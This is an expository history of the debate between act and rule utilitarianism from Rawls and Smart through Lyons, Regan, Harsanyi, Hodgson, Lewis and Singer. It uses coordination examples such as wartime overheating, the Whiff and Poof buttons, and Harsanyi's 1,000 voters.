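- However valuable the practice is, something else could be worth slightly more, and a tiny gain would then justify breaking a promise.
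- A breach harms the promise-breaker's own name more than it harms the practice of promising.
- Some promises are secret. A son may promise his dying father to deal with the estate in a certain way, with nobody else present. Breaking that promise can't weaken anyone's faith in promises, but it seems just as binding as any other.

Rawls replied that the critics and the utilitarians they had in mind both wrongly assumed that a promiser is free to decide by weighing the consequences. The point of promising is to give up that freedom so that other people can plan on what the promiser will do. If a man's only explanation for breaking a promise was that breaking it was best on the whole, his hearers would wonder whether he knew what a promise was. Adults correct a child who offers this excuse, and learning that it doesn't count is part of learning what promising is.

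The practice of promising does allow other excuses. Rawls thought that utilitarians would want every practice to accept the defence that following it would have had extremely severe consequences. A man who misses an appointment because he is taking an injured stranger to hospital has a good excuse. In Ross's case, where breaking the promise would produce 1,001 units of good instead of 1,000, the promiser has no such excuse.

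Rawls thought philosophers had missed this because they misunderstood rules. On what he called the summary conception, a rule is a record of past decisions. People decide many similar cases by utility, notice that the answer is usually the same, and adopt that answer as a rule to save time. On the practice conception, rules create the activity they govern. Anyone can throw a ball or swing a bat without the rules of baseball, but nobody can steal a base without them.

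| | Summary conception | Practice conception |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Individual cases, which people can describe without the rule | The rule, without which the action would not exist |
| What utility evaluates | Each action | The practice as a whole |
| When a person may set the rule aside | Whenever it seems to give the wrong answer in her case | Only when the practice itself allows an exception |
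| Rawls's example | Not telling a dying patient what his illness is | Three strikes in baseball |

Rawls said that promising and punishment work like baseball. If a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole on this occasion, people would take it as a joke. He might reasonably argue that baseball would be a better game with four strikes, but then he would be proposing a new rule for everyone. People couldn't have discovered from experience that it is usually best to keep promises, because there were no promises until they had the practice of keeping them.

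### Actions outside a practice, and leaving one

Rawls acknowledged in his last footnote that practices define relatively few of the actions in moral life, and that his account suits law and law-like reasoning better. People can kill, hurt or help one another without a practice that defines those actions. The same seems true of telling a patient the truth, since Rawls used that case to illustrate the summary conception. His argument therefore leaves open that an act utilitarian is right about every action of this kind, including the lies in Harrod's example.

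The argument leaves a gap even within a practice. The son who promised his father knows that "it was best on the whole" is no defence under the rules of promising, but he may still want to break his word. Rawls answered that the son can question the rules only by taking up the office of a reformer and asking whether the practice should change. As a reformer he would find good reason to leave it alone, because if the practice allowed appeals to utility in such cases, nobody could give or ask for the kind of promise that dying people want. But the son could also leave the practice as it is and break this one promise in secret. The rules of promising do not settle whether he should do so, just as the rules of baseball settle how many strikes a batter gets but not whether he should finish the game.

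McCloskey's sheriff is in the same position as the son. He doesn't claim that the law allows him to frame anyone, and he isn't asking for a law that would. Rawls gave good reasons to think no sensible legislature would pass one. Whether the sheriff should act without authority is a question about a single action, and an act utilitarian will answer it as before.

### Smart's charge of rule worship

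Smart published his attack on the rule view in 1956, a year after Rawls's paper, but didn't discuss Rawls. He criticized the rule views he found in Austin, in Urmson's reading of Mill, and in recent books by Stephen Toulmin and Patrick Nowell-Smith. He called his own view "extreme" utilitarianism and theirs "restricted". On the restricted view, people look directly at an action's consequences only if two rules conflict or no rule applies.

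Smart borrowed a distinction from A. K. Stout, who had written about the question "But suppose everyone did the same?" in 1954. Sometimes a person who asks it is making the causal point that others will probably follow, and an extreme utilitarian counts that influence among an action's effects. At other times the point is purely hypothetical. Someone may insist that failing to vote is wrong because mass abstention would be bad, even after seeing proof that one person's abstention influences nobody. Harrod's test is hypothetical in this sense.

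Smart's central argument concerns a rule that gives the best results in 99% of cases. He agreed that it is an excellent rule of thumb for anyone short of time or doubtful of her own impartiality. But he imagined a person who has worked out the consequences, has good reason to trust her calculations, and knows that breaking the rule would do more good on this occasion. He thought it "monstrous" that she should still keep it. He argued that letting people suffer avoidable misery for the sake of the rule treats it as a kind of idol, and he called this "superstitious rule-worship".

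The argument depends on the idea that the reasons for having a rule are not reasons to follow it when it fails. Smart could understand why someone would do an action because it has the best results, but not why she should do it because it belongs to a class of actions that usually do. He compared this to picking a man for the Australian cricket team because all his brothers had played for it. The brothers' record is a reason to look at him closely, but no reason to pick him once the selectors know he can't play.

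Smart tested the point on a secret promise much like the one in Rawls's paper. A friend dying on a desert island makes him promise to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he realises that a hospital could do far more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it would not weaken anyone else's faith in promises. It would slightly weaken his own habit of keeping them, and he would feel uneasy whenever he had to lie about what his friend had asked. Smart thought he should still give the money to the hospital, but admitted that in practice he would almost certainly keep the promise. Following Sidgwick on praise and blame, he also thought that if he broke it, anyone who found out, perhaps from a note in a bottle, would be right to condemn him.

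According to Rawls, a man who talks this way doesn't understand what a promise is. Smart's man does understand, and he knows that he is breaking a promise and that the practice gives him no excuse, but he thinks something else matters more than having an excuse. To say that he is wrong, a rule utilitarian has to explain why the rules of the best practice should bind him here, when nobody will learn of the breach and the hospital's patients will suffer if he keeps his word. Berkeley could have said that God had commanded us to follow the rules. The rule utilitarians of the 1950s had no such answer, and the charge of rule worship embarrassed them more than it would have embarrassed Ross, who never said that the point of keeping promises was to make people happier.

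The rule of the road seems to be a driver's only reason for keeping left in Britain, since it makes no difference which side people drive on as long as they all choose the same one. Smart replied to this apparent counterexample to his view that the rule matters as evidence of what other drivers will do. If the other drivers were "super-anarchists" who always did the opposite of what the law required, a sensible driver who knew that the law required keeping left would drive on the right.

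Smart's weakest discussion concerns fairness, which Ewing had treated as the heart of the matter. During a hot summer the authorities forbid people to water their gardens. One man secretly waters a hidden flower bed, using too little water to matter, and sends the flowers anonymously to a home for old ladies. Smart said that there were two sides to this case, because the strain of keeping the secret might do about as much harm as the flowers did good. He did not count the unfairness to the man's neighbours as a further reason against watering. He added that in a society of extreme utilitarians nobody would water a garden, since whatever was rational for one of them would be rational for all. That doesn't follow, because if everyone else refrains, one person's watering is harmless again, and by Smart's own standard someone should do it. Smart later wrote that the 1956 article contained "bad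 errors", and in his 1973 book with Williams he separately treated cases where each person's best choice depends on what the others choose.

### "Some do and some don't"

The 1973 book also contains Smart's shortest statement of the charge. A rule utilitarian may defend keeping a rule by saying that it would be better for everybody to keep it than for nobody to. Smart answered that some people may keep it while others don't. With the invented figures for Harrod's lies, a million lies are much worse than none, but nobody chooses between those two outcomes. If 200 other people will lie whatever a person does, she chooses between 200 lies and 201, and the extra lie does 4 units of good.

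This fully answers anyone who treats the results of general lying as results of this lie, but it does not answer Ewing. A man who stays at home while others fight knows that some will enlist and some won't, and people resent him for relying on those who do. Smart thought it easy to make a bare attachment to rules look superstitious, but he conceded that it was harder to argue against someone who adds principles of justice and fair distribution to the utilitarian principle. He did not claim he could prove his own view. He appealed to his readers' benevolence, the wish for everyone to be happy, and to their dislike of avoidable suffering.

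The framing case is the hardest one for that appeal. Sprigge (1965), in *A utilitarian reply to Dr. McCloskey*, argued that such examples are often fanciful and so lose much of their force. He also thought that a moral theory that never clashed with ordinary opinion would be useless for criticising it. By 1973 Smart had gone further, accepting that an act utilitarian could face circumstances where he ought to do something unjust, if the injustice really was the lesser evil. Smart was not happy with this consequence and hoped that such circumstances were possible only in theory. A critic who is certain that framing an innocent man is always wrong will take this as a refutation. Smart thought that the alternative was to let more innocent people suffer, and he would not treat his own unhappiness about the verdict as proof that it was false.

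Framing an innocent person is a problem for rule utilitarians too. If they forbid it whatever the consequences, Smart can accuse them of rule worship. If they allow exceptions to prevent a great enough harm, they have to say how great, and why the same reasoning doesn't permit exceptions to prevent lesser harms. In later decades, they usually replied that the best set of rules would include a rule about preventing disasters.

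### Brandt's names

Smart's words "extreme" and "restricted" did not last. Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, used "act-utilitarianism" and "rule-utilitarianism" in *Ethical Theory* (1959), and Smart soon preferred them to his own. The new names grouped together people who had argued for rather different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of writers often classed as rule consequentialists includes Harrod, Toulmin, Urmson and Brandt, with Rawls's 1955 paper under "see also".

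Smart divided rule utilitarians according to whether they meant actual rules or possible ones. He took Toulmin to mean the rules a society already has, and Harrod to mean rules that would do good if everyone followed them. The difference matters most when other people behave badly. On the first view, a person who lives among habitual liars has no rule of truthfulness to keep, but on the second she may have to tell the truth however many of them lie. Moore, by contrast, had seen no point in keeping a useful rule that nobody else keeps.

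## Whether acts and rules give different verdicts, 1965–1980

### Lyons's collapse argument

Smart accused rule utilitarians of keeping a rule even when they know that breaking it would do more good. In *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), David Lyons argued that a consistent rule utilitarian would never be in that position. His argument applies to rule views like Harrod's, but not to views on which people should keep the rules their society already has.

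Smart summarised the argument in his half of the book he wrote with Williams. Suppose the rule is "do not steal", and on some occasion stealing would have the best consequences. A rule utilitarian, who chooses rules by their consequences, then has evidence that "do not steal, except in circumstances like these" is a better rule, because it would work just as well everywhere else and better here. She should add every other beneficial exception for the same reason. Anything that would lead an act utilitarian to break the rule would lead a rule utilitarian to rewrite it, so the finished rules would require exactly the acts that act utilitarianism requires. Philosophers call such theories extensionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same verdicts even if they explain them differently.

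With a 10% chance of discovery, Anna should break her promise to Ben according to act utilitarianism, but keep it according to the rule of promise-keeping. If the figures are right, though, the rule "keep your promises, except where the gain is this large and the chance of discovery is below 20%" has better consequences than the plain rule. A rule utilitarian who adopts it agrees with the act utilitarian in both rows of the table.

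Lyons paid particular attention to threshold effects, where an act does harm only after enough people have done it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lawn recovers from up to 50 crossings a day but dies if there are more. It would be bad if everyone crossed, so a simple rule forbids crossing, but an act utilitarian would let the first 50 people take the short cut. Lyons argued that crossing after 10 people and crossing after 50 are different kinds of act because they have different effects. The rule utilitarian should therefore ask what would happen if everyone crossed whenever fewer than 50 others had. Fifty people would save time and the grass would live, so the best rule permits what act utilitarianism permits.

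Ewing had argued that it would be unfair to let a man who stays at home in wartime count other people's conduct among his circumstances. A utilitarian has trouble appealing to fairness here. The number of others who have enlisted affects what one more recruit will achieve, and someone who judges rules only by their results has no ground for ignoring something that changes the results.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rule consequentialism, this would be so damaging because, if the endlessly amended rules require the same acts as act utilitarianism, there seems to be no reason not to use the simpler theory. Later rule consequentialists answered that people have to learn the rules, and that long lists of exceptions are hard to teach and easy to abuse. Lyons, however, was considering rules that people keep perfectly. He was not defending act utilitarianism either,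 since he rejected utilitarianism altogether.

### Smart's single rule

Richard Brandt and the Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare had made similar arguments in 1963. Smart thought that the collapse went further than any of them had claimed. A rule has to cover an indefinite number of unforeseen situations, so however many exceptions people add to the rule about promises, a new case may arise in which it gives the wrong answer. The only rule that avoids this problem is "maximize probable benefit", so Smart concluded that an adequate rule utilitarianism would consist of that rule alone. It would then be act utilitarianism itself, not a separate theory that gives the same verdicts.

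A rule utilitarian can reject Smart's standard for an adequate set of rules. Smart counted a rule as defective if it ever led to a worse result than some other available act, but a rule utilitarian may accept an occasional loss in return for a simple rule. Lyons's argument is harder to dismiss because it starts from the rule utilitarian's own reason for choosing rules. But it assumes that if a rule improves the result in each case, taken one at a time, it improves the result when everyone follows it. Smart himself could not see how to apply the argument where what one person should do depends on what another does, and the other's choice depends on the first person's.

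### Overheating in wartime

Brandt had described a case of this kind in 1959. In wartime England, the government asks people to heat their homes to no more than 50°F, to save gas and electricity. A French utilitarian living there expects nearly everyone to comply. He reasons that a few warm homes will do no harm and that he would be much more comfortable at 70°F, so he turns up the heating. Brandt objected that the results would be disastrous if everyone reasoned this way.

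Smart accepted that the Frenchman in Brandt's example should turn up his heating if he could keep it secret, but thought that people should condemn and punish him if they found out. Brandt had also imagined members of the Cabinet doing the same, because they knew that most people were making the sacrifice of using less heat and that supplies were reasonably good. Smart agreed that the outcry would change the calculation if the news was likely to leak. Where the calculation still offended common sense, he answered, "So much the worse for common sense ethics!" As for Brandt's objection, the Frenchman's reasoning relied on the factual premise that few others would reason as he did, which would be false if everyone did.

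Only a utilitarian living among people who are mostly not utilitarians can give that reply. Smart therefore asked what the Frenchman should do if everyone else were also a convinced and rational act utilitarian. Each person would need to know what the others were going to do before deciding.

In an invented example, each of 100 households gains 10 units of comfort by overheating its home. If n households overheat, the damage to the country is n² units, so the net benefit is 10n − n².

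| Households that overheat | Comfort | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Five | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| All 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | −9,000 |

If everybody keeps the government's limit, the total is 0. If nobody keeps it, the total is −9,000, which is the disaster Brandt had in mind. The limit is better than having nobody comply, but the total is highest, at 25, when exactly five households overheat. A rule that requires the same conduct of everyone therefore gives up some well-being.

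An act utilitarian considers one household at a time. If k other households are overheating, one more household gains 10 and raises the damage from k² to (k + 1)², an increase of 2k + 1. The net effect is 9 − 2k. The Frenchman among obedient neighbours therefore does 9 units of good. With four others overheating, one more household adds 1 unit, but with five others it subtracts 1. Five is the only number of overheating households at which all 100 do what act utilitarianism requires. Each of the five would lower the total good by stopping, and each of the other 95 would lower it by joining in.

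So if every household did what act utilitarianism requires, they would produce the best possible total. But any five households will do, and there are more than 75 million ways to choose them from 100. If the households decided one after another and could see the earlier choices, the first five would overheat and the rest would refrain. Lyons's method would work as it does on the lawn, with the rule "overheat only if fewer than five others are doing so". When the households all decide at once, nobody can tell whether the exception applies. If each expects the others to refrain, they all overheat and the total is −9,000.

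### Throwing dice

Smart borrowed a solution from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another. A household can use a mixed strategy, which means leaving its choice to chance. For instance, it might throw dice and overheat only after a certain number of sixes in a row. Let p be the probability that any one household overheats, a the benefit to each household that does, f(n) the damage when n households overheat, and pₙ the probability that exactly n of the m households do so. The expected total is then:

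V = p₁(a − f(1)) + p₂(2a − f(2)) + … + pₘ(ma − f(m))

In the invented example, the expected comfort is 10 × 100p, or 1,000p. To find the expected damage, think of n² as a count of pairs, in which each overheating household pairs with every overheating household, including itself. There are 100 pairs of a household with itself, each of which counts with probability p. The other 9,900 pairs each count with probability p², because both households have to overheat. This gives:

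Expected total = 1,000p − (100p + 9,900p²) = 900p − 9,900p²

The expected total is highest, at about 20.5, when p is 1/22, or about 0.045. On average, four or five households then overheat. The expected total falls short of 25 because sometimes two households will overheat and sometimes eight, and either number gives a total of only 16. Rolling two sixes in a row, which has a probability of 1/36, would be a rough substitute for the ideal p and give an expected total of about 17.4.

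Using dice is therefore better than universal obedience but worse than an arrangement that names five households. Smart thought that in real cases p would be so close to zero that an act utilitarian would obey the government. In the example, using dice yields only about 0.2 units more per household than obedience, so a little trouble in working out p would cancel the gain. He valued the calculation for the theoretical insight it gave.

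It is less clear that act utilitarianism yields this solution. If each of the other 99 households overheats with probability 1/22, an average of 4.5 will overheat. One more household overheating then changes the expected total by 9 − (2 × 4.5) = 0, so act utilitarianism permits the household to overheat, refrain or throw dice. Yet if many households overheated, the result would be very bad. The reason to throw dice seems to be that it would be best if everyone did, which is how a rule utilitarian reasons.

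Smart saw this difficulty and asked whether act utilitarians would have any grounds for expecting one another to adopt the same strategy. He found them in *Convention* (1969), by the philosopher David Lewis, and in earlier work by the economist Thomas Schelling. Two parachutists who have landed apart in enemy country and need to meet will both walk to the bridge if it is the only striking feature on the map. No rule tells them to go there, but each goes because he expects the other to. Smart thought that act utilitarians could treat this tendency like any other fact that affects the results of an act. Since Lewis had shown that conventions can exist without rules, relying on them did not make a person a rule utilitarian.

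Smart added that even if the solution turned out to be a kind of rule utilitarianism, it would be an unusual kind, because it would apply only among utilitarians and would not tell everyone to do the same thing. His appeal to conventions explains how people can arrive at a common pattern, but the pattern may not be a good one. If the parachutists both expect to meet at a distant bridge when a safer place is nearby, each still does best by going to the bridge.

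### Two people and two buttons

In the heating case, all outcomes in which every household does what act utilitarianism requires are equally good. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard had already shown in *Rule Utilitarianism: Merely an Illusory Alternative?* (1965) that this is not true of every case. When each person's best choice depends on the other's, two people can both do the right thing by act utilitarian standards and still produce a poor result together. Gibbard returned to the subject in his 1971 dissertation, *Utilitarianism and Coordination*.

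The best-known version of the case comes from Donald Regan, in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Whiff and Poof each have a button, and neither can influence what the other does. The value of the result depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

If both push, each has acted rightly, since the total would have fallen from 10 to 0 if either had not pushed. If neither pushes, each has also acted rightly, since the total would have fallen from 6 to 0 if only one had pushed. So Whiff and Poof can both satisfy act utilitarianism, without any mistake or bad luck, and still produce 4 units less than they could have.

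Lyons's method goes wrong in this case. The rule "push your button" produces 10 if both people keep it, but gives a bad result when the other person doesn't push. Lyons's method therefore adds an exception, making the rule "push your button, unless the other person does not push his". The amended rule matches act utilitarianism exactly. But Whiff and Poof also keep it when neither pushes, because each one's failure to push makes the exception apply to the other. The exception improves the outcome whenever the other person's choice is fixed, yet two people who keep the amended rule may get only 6, instead of the 10 they would be certain to get by keeping the plain rule. A rule utilitarian who judges rules by the results of everyone's keeping them should therefore reject the amendment.

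The lawn example did not raise this problem because the number of people who have already crossed is settled before the next person arrives. Regan thought Lyons had specified a person's circumstances incorrectly.

Part of the collapse argument still holds. Regan proved that whenever a group of people produce the best result they can, each member has done what act utilitarianism requires. If one of them could have improved the result by acting differently, it wouldn't have been the best. So people who all keep the best rules, and thereby produce the best result, never act wrongly by the act utilitarian's standard. But people can all act rightly by that standard without producing the best result.

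The rule utilitarian's refusal to amend the rule can also lead to a worse outcome. If Poof will not push, a person who keeps the rule "push your button" gets 0 when he could have had 6. The essay *Co-operative Utilitarianism* observes that rule-based and collective theories fail most plainly when only one person follows them.

### Whether act utilitarians would simply push

Many people feel that Whiff and Poof would obviously both push. In defence of act utilitarianism, J. L. Mackie argued that two rational people of goodwill, each knowing this of the other, would choose the actions that led to the highest total. Regan agreed that they should push, but denied that act utilitarianism requires them to. It requires Whiff to do whatever is best given what Poof does, so if Poof doesn't push, Whiff shouldn't either. Mackie's two people are using common sense when they look for the best combination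 of acts and do their parts in it, and act utilitarians cannot assume that this is the same as following their own principle.

Act utilitarianism can require people in identical situations to act differently. Regan showed this with different figures, in answer to the argument that Whiff and Poof must act alike because their situations are identical, and so should both push. Suppose the total is 3 if both push, 4 if only one pushes and 0 if neither does. If they have to act alike, they should both push and get 3, but act utilitarianism requires exactly one of them to push. As in the heating case, randomizing does not guarantee the best result. The best common strategy is for each to push with a probability of 80%, which gives an expected total of 3.2.

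Another suggestion is that Whiff, knowing nothing about Poof, should treat both of Poof's choices as equally likely. Pushing is then worth (½ × 10) + (½ × 0) = 5, and not pushing is worth 3. If Poof reasons the same way, they both push and get 10. Regan showed that this success depends on the particular numbers. Suppose the total is 5, rather than 0, when Whiff pushes and Poof does not, and everything else stays the same. Whiff now compares 7.5 for pushing with 3 for not pushing, so he pushes. Poof compares 5 for pushing with 5.5 for not pushing, so he doesn't push. Together they get 5, less than if neither had pushed.

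Even with the original figures, pushing has the higher expected value only if Whiff thinks there is at least a 37.5% chance that Poof will push. If both start with a lower estimate, reasoning about each other will confirm it. *Act utilitarianism and dynamic deliberation* (1994) examines a method of calculating expected utility that act utilitarians might use to solve cases like this, and concludes that it fails even when they know that the others are act utilitarians too.

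An agreement to push does not settle the matter by itself. Regan pointed out that if both people break it, each has still done what was best given what the other did.

Regan's case is stronger as an objection to act utilitarianism's criterion of rightness than as a prediction about people. Most pairs of well-meaning people would probably both push, and Smart's parachutists suggest that they would do so because 10 is the most striking number in the table. But a theory of right action should explain what Whiff and Poof have done wrong when neither pushes, and act utilitarianism implies that neither has done anything wrong.

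### Harsanyi's voters

The same structure can arise in much larger groups. In *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory* (1977), the game theorist John Harsanyi concluded that Brandt and Lyons's claim that the act and rule views are equivalent was "definitely false". He thought the two views differed mainly in their expectation effects and incentive effects, the ways people change their own behaviour because of what they expect others to do. To give the claim the best possible chance, he set both effects aside and analysed three voting situations in which the only difficulty was coordination, and he found that the two views still had different practical implications.

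In a 1980 paper, Harsanyi gave an example in which 1,000 voters all favour a very desirable measure that will pass only if every one of them votes for it. Voting is a small inconvenience, and the voters can't communicate or find out how many others are voting. If they are act utilitarians, each treats the others' choices as given. Harsanyi thought that each would vote only if "reasonably sure" that the other 999 would, so the measure would probably fail. If they are rule utilitarians, each looks for the strategy that would be best if all rule utilitarians used it, so they all vote and the measure passes.

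Wolfgang Schwarz's 2014 essay *Consequentialism and voting* disputes the last step. Schwarz supposed that the measure is worth 2,000 units in total and that each vote subtracts 1 unit.

| | All 999 others vote | 998 others vote |
|---|---|---|
| She votes | 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 | −999 |
| She stays at home | −999 | −998 |

Her vote gains 1,999 units if all the others vote, and otherwise loses 1. Voting therefore has the higher expected value if there is more than a 1 in 2,000 chance that all the others will vote, which is far less than the probability she would need to be reasonably sure of it.

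Schwarz's arithmetic is right, but the condition is harder to meet than it sounds. If each of the other 999 people independently has a 99% chance of voting, the chance that they all vote is only about 1 in 23,000, and an act utilitarian should stay at home. She should vote only if each person's chance is above about 99.24%. She can therefore seriously doubt that everyone else will vote and still vote herself, as long as she is nearly certain of each individual.

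This case, like the buttons, has two stable outcomes. Each person acts rightly if everyone votes, which gives a total of 1,000, and also if nobody votes, which gives a total of 0, because a single vote would then be wasted. A reader who commented on Schwarz's essay noticed a third possibility, in which each person votes with a probability of about 99.24% and nobody has any reason to change. About 992 people then vote, but the measure almost never passes, and the expected total is about −991. Leaving the choice to chance worked fairly well for the heating because one or two households too many did little harm, but it is useless here because a single absence defeats the measure.

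Schwarz also questioned whether a group of rule utilitarians would do better in practice, since people fall ill or forget to vote. If there is more than a 50% chance that at least one of the 1,000 voters will be missing, people who always try to vote will do worse on average than people who always stay at home. The risk reaches that level when each person has about a 0.07% chance of a mishap. Harsanyi could accept this, because a rule utilitarian who knew the risk would choose the rule of staying at home. The example therefore supports the claim that rule utilitarians choose whichever common strategy is better, which is not always voting.

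Much like Mackie, Schwarz was inclined to say that ideal act utilitarians should expect one another to aim for the best stable outcome. In the discussion of the essay, he admitted that standard decision theory did not include this requirement.

### Co-operative utilitarianism

Regan thought that act and rule utilitarians were each defending something reasonable. Act utilitarians want a theory under which anyone who follows it does the most good she can, given what other people do, while rule utilitarians want one under which people do the most good they can together if everyone follows it. Regan proved that no theory can do both if it sorts the acts open to a person into right and wrong ones, perhaps depending on what other people do, and asks only that the person do one of the right acts.

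The proof uses the two buttons. Suppose a theory of this kind satisfies the act utilitarian's demand. If Poof doesn't push, the theory must count not pushing as Whiff's only right act, since 6 is better than 0. For the same reason, if Whiff doesn't push, not pushing must be Poof's only right act. So if neither pushes, both have followed the theory but produced 6 instead of 10, and the theory fails to satisfy the rule utilitarian's demand. Adding exceptions can't avoid this result, since every rule of the form "do this act in these circumstances" belongs to the kind of theory that the proof covers.

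Regan therefore proposed a different kind of theory, which he called co-operative utilitarianism. It holds that each person should co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best consequences possible, given how those who are not co-operating behave. Each person first finds out who else is willing and able to co-operate, and then does her part in the best plan for that group.

If Whiff and Poof are both co-operators, they identify each other and push, for a total of 10. If Poof is not a co-operator and is not going to push, Whiff is a group of one and does best not to push either, for a total of 6. Regan called a theory "adaptable" if the people who follow it, however many or few, always produce the best result they can together. An adaptable theory satisfies both demands, because its followers may be a single person or the whole population.

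Regan traced the idea to a neglected passage by Harrod. Besides asking what would happen if everyone told a certain sort of lie, Harrod had asked whether people should keep a useful practice that many others ignore. He answered that they should if the gain from all conscientious people keeping it was large enough. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed this as circular or self-contradictory. His objection is understandable, because Poof's willingness to co-operate may depend on whether he thinks Whiff is willing, and Whiff's may depend in the same way on Poof's. Regan devoted two difficult chapters and an appendix to showing that people can identify one another as co-operators without contradiction.

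The theory gains its advantage by requiring a particular decision procedure. Under act utilitarianism, it doesn't matter how Whiff decides. If he and Poof both push on a whim, they have acted rightly. They have not done what Regan's theory requires, because they have not co-operated, even though the total is 10. The procedure also has consequences, such as the time and effort of finding out who is willing to help, which Regan left out when he defined an adaptable theory. The theory's followers are certain to choose the best combination of acts, but the burden of choosing it might outweigh the gain. Regan admitted that this was a defect but argued that it was minor. He set aside, as pathological, cases such as those involving a "mad telepath", in which how a person reasons might matter more than what she does.

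Regan did not expect his theory to change much in daily life. Act utilitarians already relied on rules of thumb and the power of example, and rule utilitarians already made allowances for how people really behave, so the rival theories tended to recommend the same conduct. He wanted to settle how best to understand the idea that people should produce good consequences.

Philosophers still disagree about whether a single principle can do this. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our Best*, objects that act utilitarians treat the world as something fixed, to which a person reacts. Other people are moral agents too, and what they think they ought to do helps determine her options. A group of altruists who all follow act utilitarian reasons will often do worse than if each asked what they should do as a team. Hayward holds that individual reasons and team reasons are both fundamental.

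## Whether act utilitarians could trust one another, 1967–1982

Whiff and Poof could both push with confidence if Whiff could tell Poof his plan and Poof had reason to believe him. In *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson argued that Poof would have no such reason if both men were fully rational act utilitarians and knew this about each other. He thought that in a society of such people, nobody could rely on promises or even ordinary statements, and its members would be worse off than people who follow rules such as "tell the truth" and "keep your promises".

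### How act utilitarians explain promises

Rawls traced the force of a promise to the rules of a practice, but act utilitarians trace it to the expectations the promise creates. Suppose Anna promises to drive Ben to the airport, so he doesn't book a taxi. If she doesn't come, he misses a flight he would have caught if she had said nothing. Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, finds this account in Bentham, Mill, Sidgwick and several later utilitarians. The promise also does some good before Anna arrives, because Ben can stop worrying and plan his day.

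The legal scholar P. S. Atiyah did not accept the account, but he thought it explained several features of promising. A promise has to reach the other person and be accepted, because otherwise it creates no expectations. Firmer expectations create a stronger obligation. People may break a promise to prevent a disaster, and a promise obtained by fraud or threats doesn't bind.

Critics reply with examples of promises that create no useful expectations. In Liberman's example, Alyssa and Brendan are strangers on a plane that has sat on the tarmac for hours. He asks her to promise to give the airline a one-star review, and she does. He will never find out whether she wrote it, one more bad review won't affect the airline, and Alyssa breaks casual promises so often that breaking another won't change her. Writing the review would only irritate her for a few minutes. Liberman thinks she still has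 at least a weak obligation to write it, which act utilitarianism cannot explain.

Cholbi (2013), in *A plethora of promises*, objects that the account also requires people to make too many promises. If Matilda and Ned would be much happier and more secure married, and Ned would accept a proposal, then on this account Matilda seems to have a duty to propose, though most people think she may choose whether to. Liberman answers that Ned may want a proposal only if Matilda makes it freely, so one made from duty would do little good. He accepts, however, that act utilitarianism must sometimes oblige people to make promises.

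Peter Singer, an Australian utilitarian, thought that such cases could never settle the matter. In *Is Act-Utilitarianism Self-Defeating?* (1972), he wrote that anyone who trusts act utilitarianism more than ordinary moral convictions will give up those convictions. He took Hodgson's argument more seriously because Hodgson judged act utilitarianism by its own standard.

### Hodgson's circle

Hodgson claimed that acting on the act utilitarian principle would probably have worse results than acting on more specific moral rules, "quite independently of the misapplication of that principle". His argument therefore does not depend on haste, bias or mistakes. It assumes that everyone is an act utilitarian, applies the theory correctly and knows that everyone else does too. In a version close to the one in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15*, notes for a university ethics course, it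 runs:

1. Promising and truth-telling do good because people rely on what others tell them.
2. People rely on a promise or a statement only if they expect the speaker to keep the promise or to be telling the truth.
3. In this society, speakers keep promises and tell the truth only when doing so has the best consequences.
4. Having made a promise gives a speaker an extra reason to keep it only if the hearer now expects her to. In the same way, a true statement is useful only if the hearer believes it.
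5. So the speaker has this reason only if she thinks that the hearer expects her to keep her word.
6. The hearer knows this, so he expects her to keep it only if he thinks that she thinks he expects it.
7. Neither of them has any independent ground for the first expectation.
8. So promising and truth-telling never get started, which is a very bad result by the act utilitarian's own standard.

Hodgson's argument allows that people can do useful things without relying on anyone's word. An act utilitarian doctor will visit a sick patient because the patient is sick. But Hodgson argues that her saying "I will come at noon" gives the patient no more reason to expect her then.

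### Lewis and the two rooms

David Lewis, whose theory of conventions Smart had used, replied in *Utilitarianism and truthfulness* (1972). In his example, two rational act utilitarians are in separate rooms, each with a red button and a green one. The result is good only if they press the same colour. One sends the other a message reporting which button he has pressed, and Lewis asks whether the other has any reason to believe it.

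Suppose that pressing the same colour is worth 10 and pressing different colours is worth nothing. Three patterns of behaviour are then stable, in the sense that neither person can do better by changing alone:

| The sender's messages | What the receiver does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | Presses the colour named | 10 |
| Always false | Presses the other colour | 10 |
| Unrelated to the facts | Ignores them and guesses | 5 |

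Hodgson was right that rational act utilitarians could be stuck in the situation he described, the bottom row, but neither their rationality nor their utilitarianism puts them there.

In an abstract on PhilArchive, Lewis objects that Hodgson tacitly let his utilitarians reason only from the facts he had stipulated. Real people in the two rooms would know other things about each other. Lewis supposed, for instance, that they know they are truthful whenever it is best for the other person to have a true belief. This knowledge is consistent with Hodgson's example and is enough to solve the problem. The receiver needs to know which button the sender pressed, so the sender reports it truthfully and the receiver believes the report.

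### Singer's small expectations

Singer argued that such people would seldom have any reason to lie, since they would lack the usual motives, such as greed and malice. The MIT lecturer objected that a kind person may still lie, for example by telling a friend that an ugly hat looks lovely. Even people with no reason to lie might also have no reason to tell the truth.

Singer's more interesting reply was that a true answer has an advantage over a false one, because a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Suppose a stranger asks which of ten buses goes to the hospital. He has a 50% chance of boarding the bus the speaker names, and otherwise he will pick one of the other nine at random. If she names the right bus, he has a 50% chance of reaching the hospital. If she names a wrong one, he gets there only if he disbelieves her and then picks the right bus, a probability of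 ½ × 1/9, or about 6%. So she should tell the truth even though he is as likely to ignore her as to believe her.

The advantage disappears when a question has only two answers. If the stranger asks whether there is a late train on Mondays, and is equally likely to believe or disbelieve the reply, a lie is as useful as the truth. Singer thought that people could rephrase such questions to allow more answers. The lecturer imagined adding possibilities about whether the moon is made of cheese, and pointed out that both people would disregard them.

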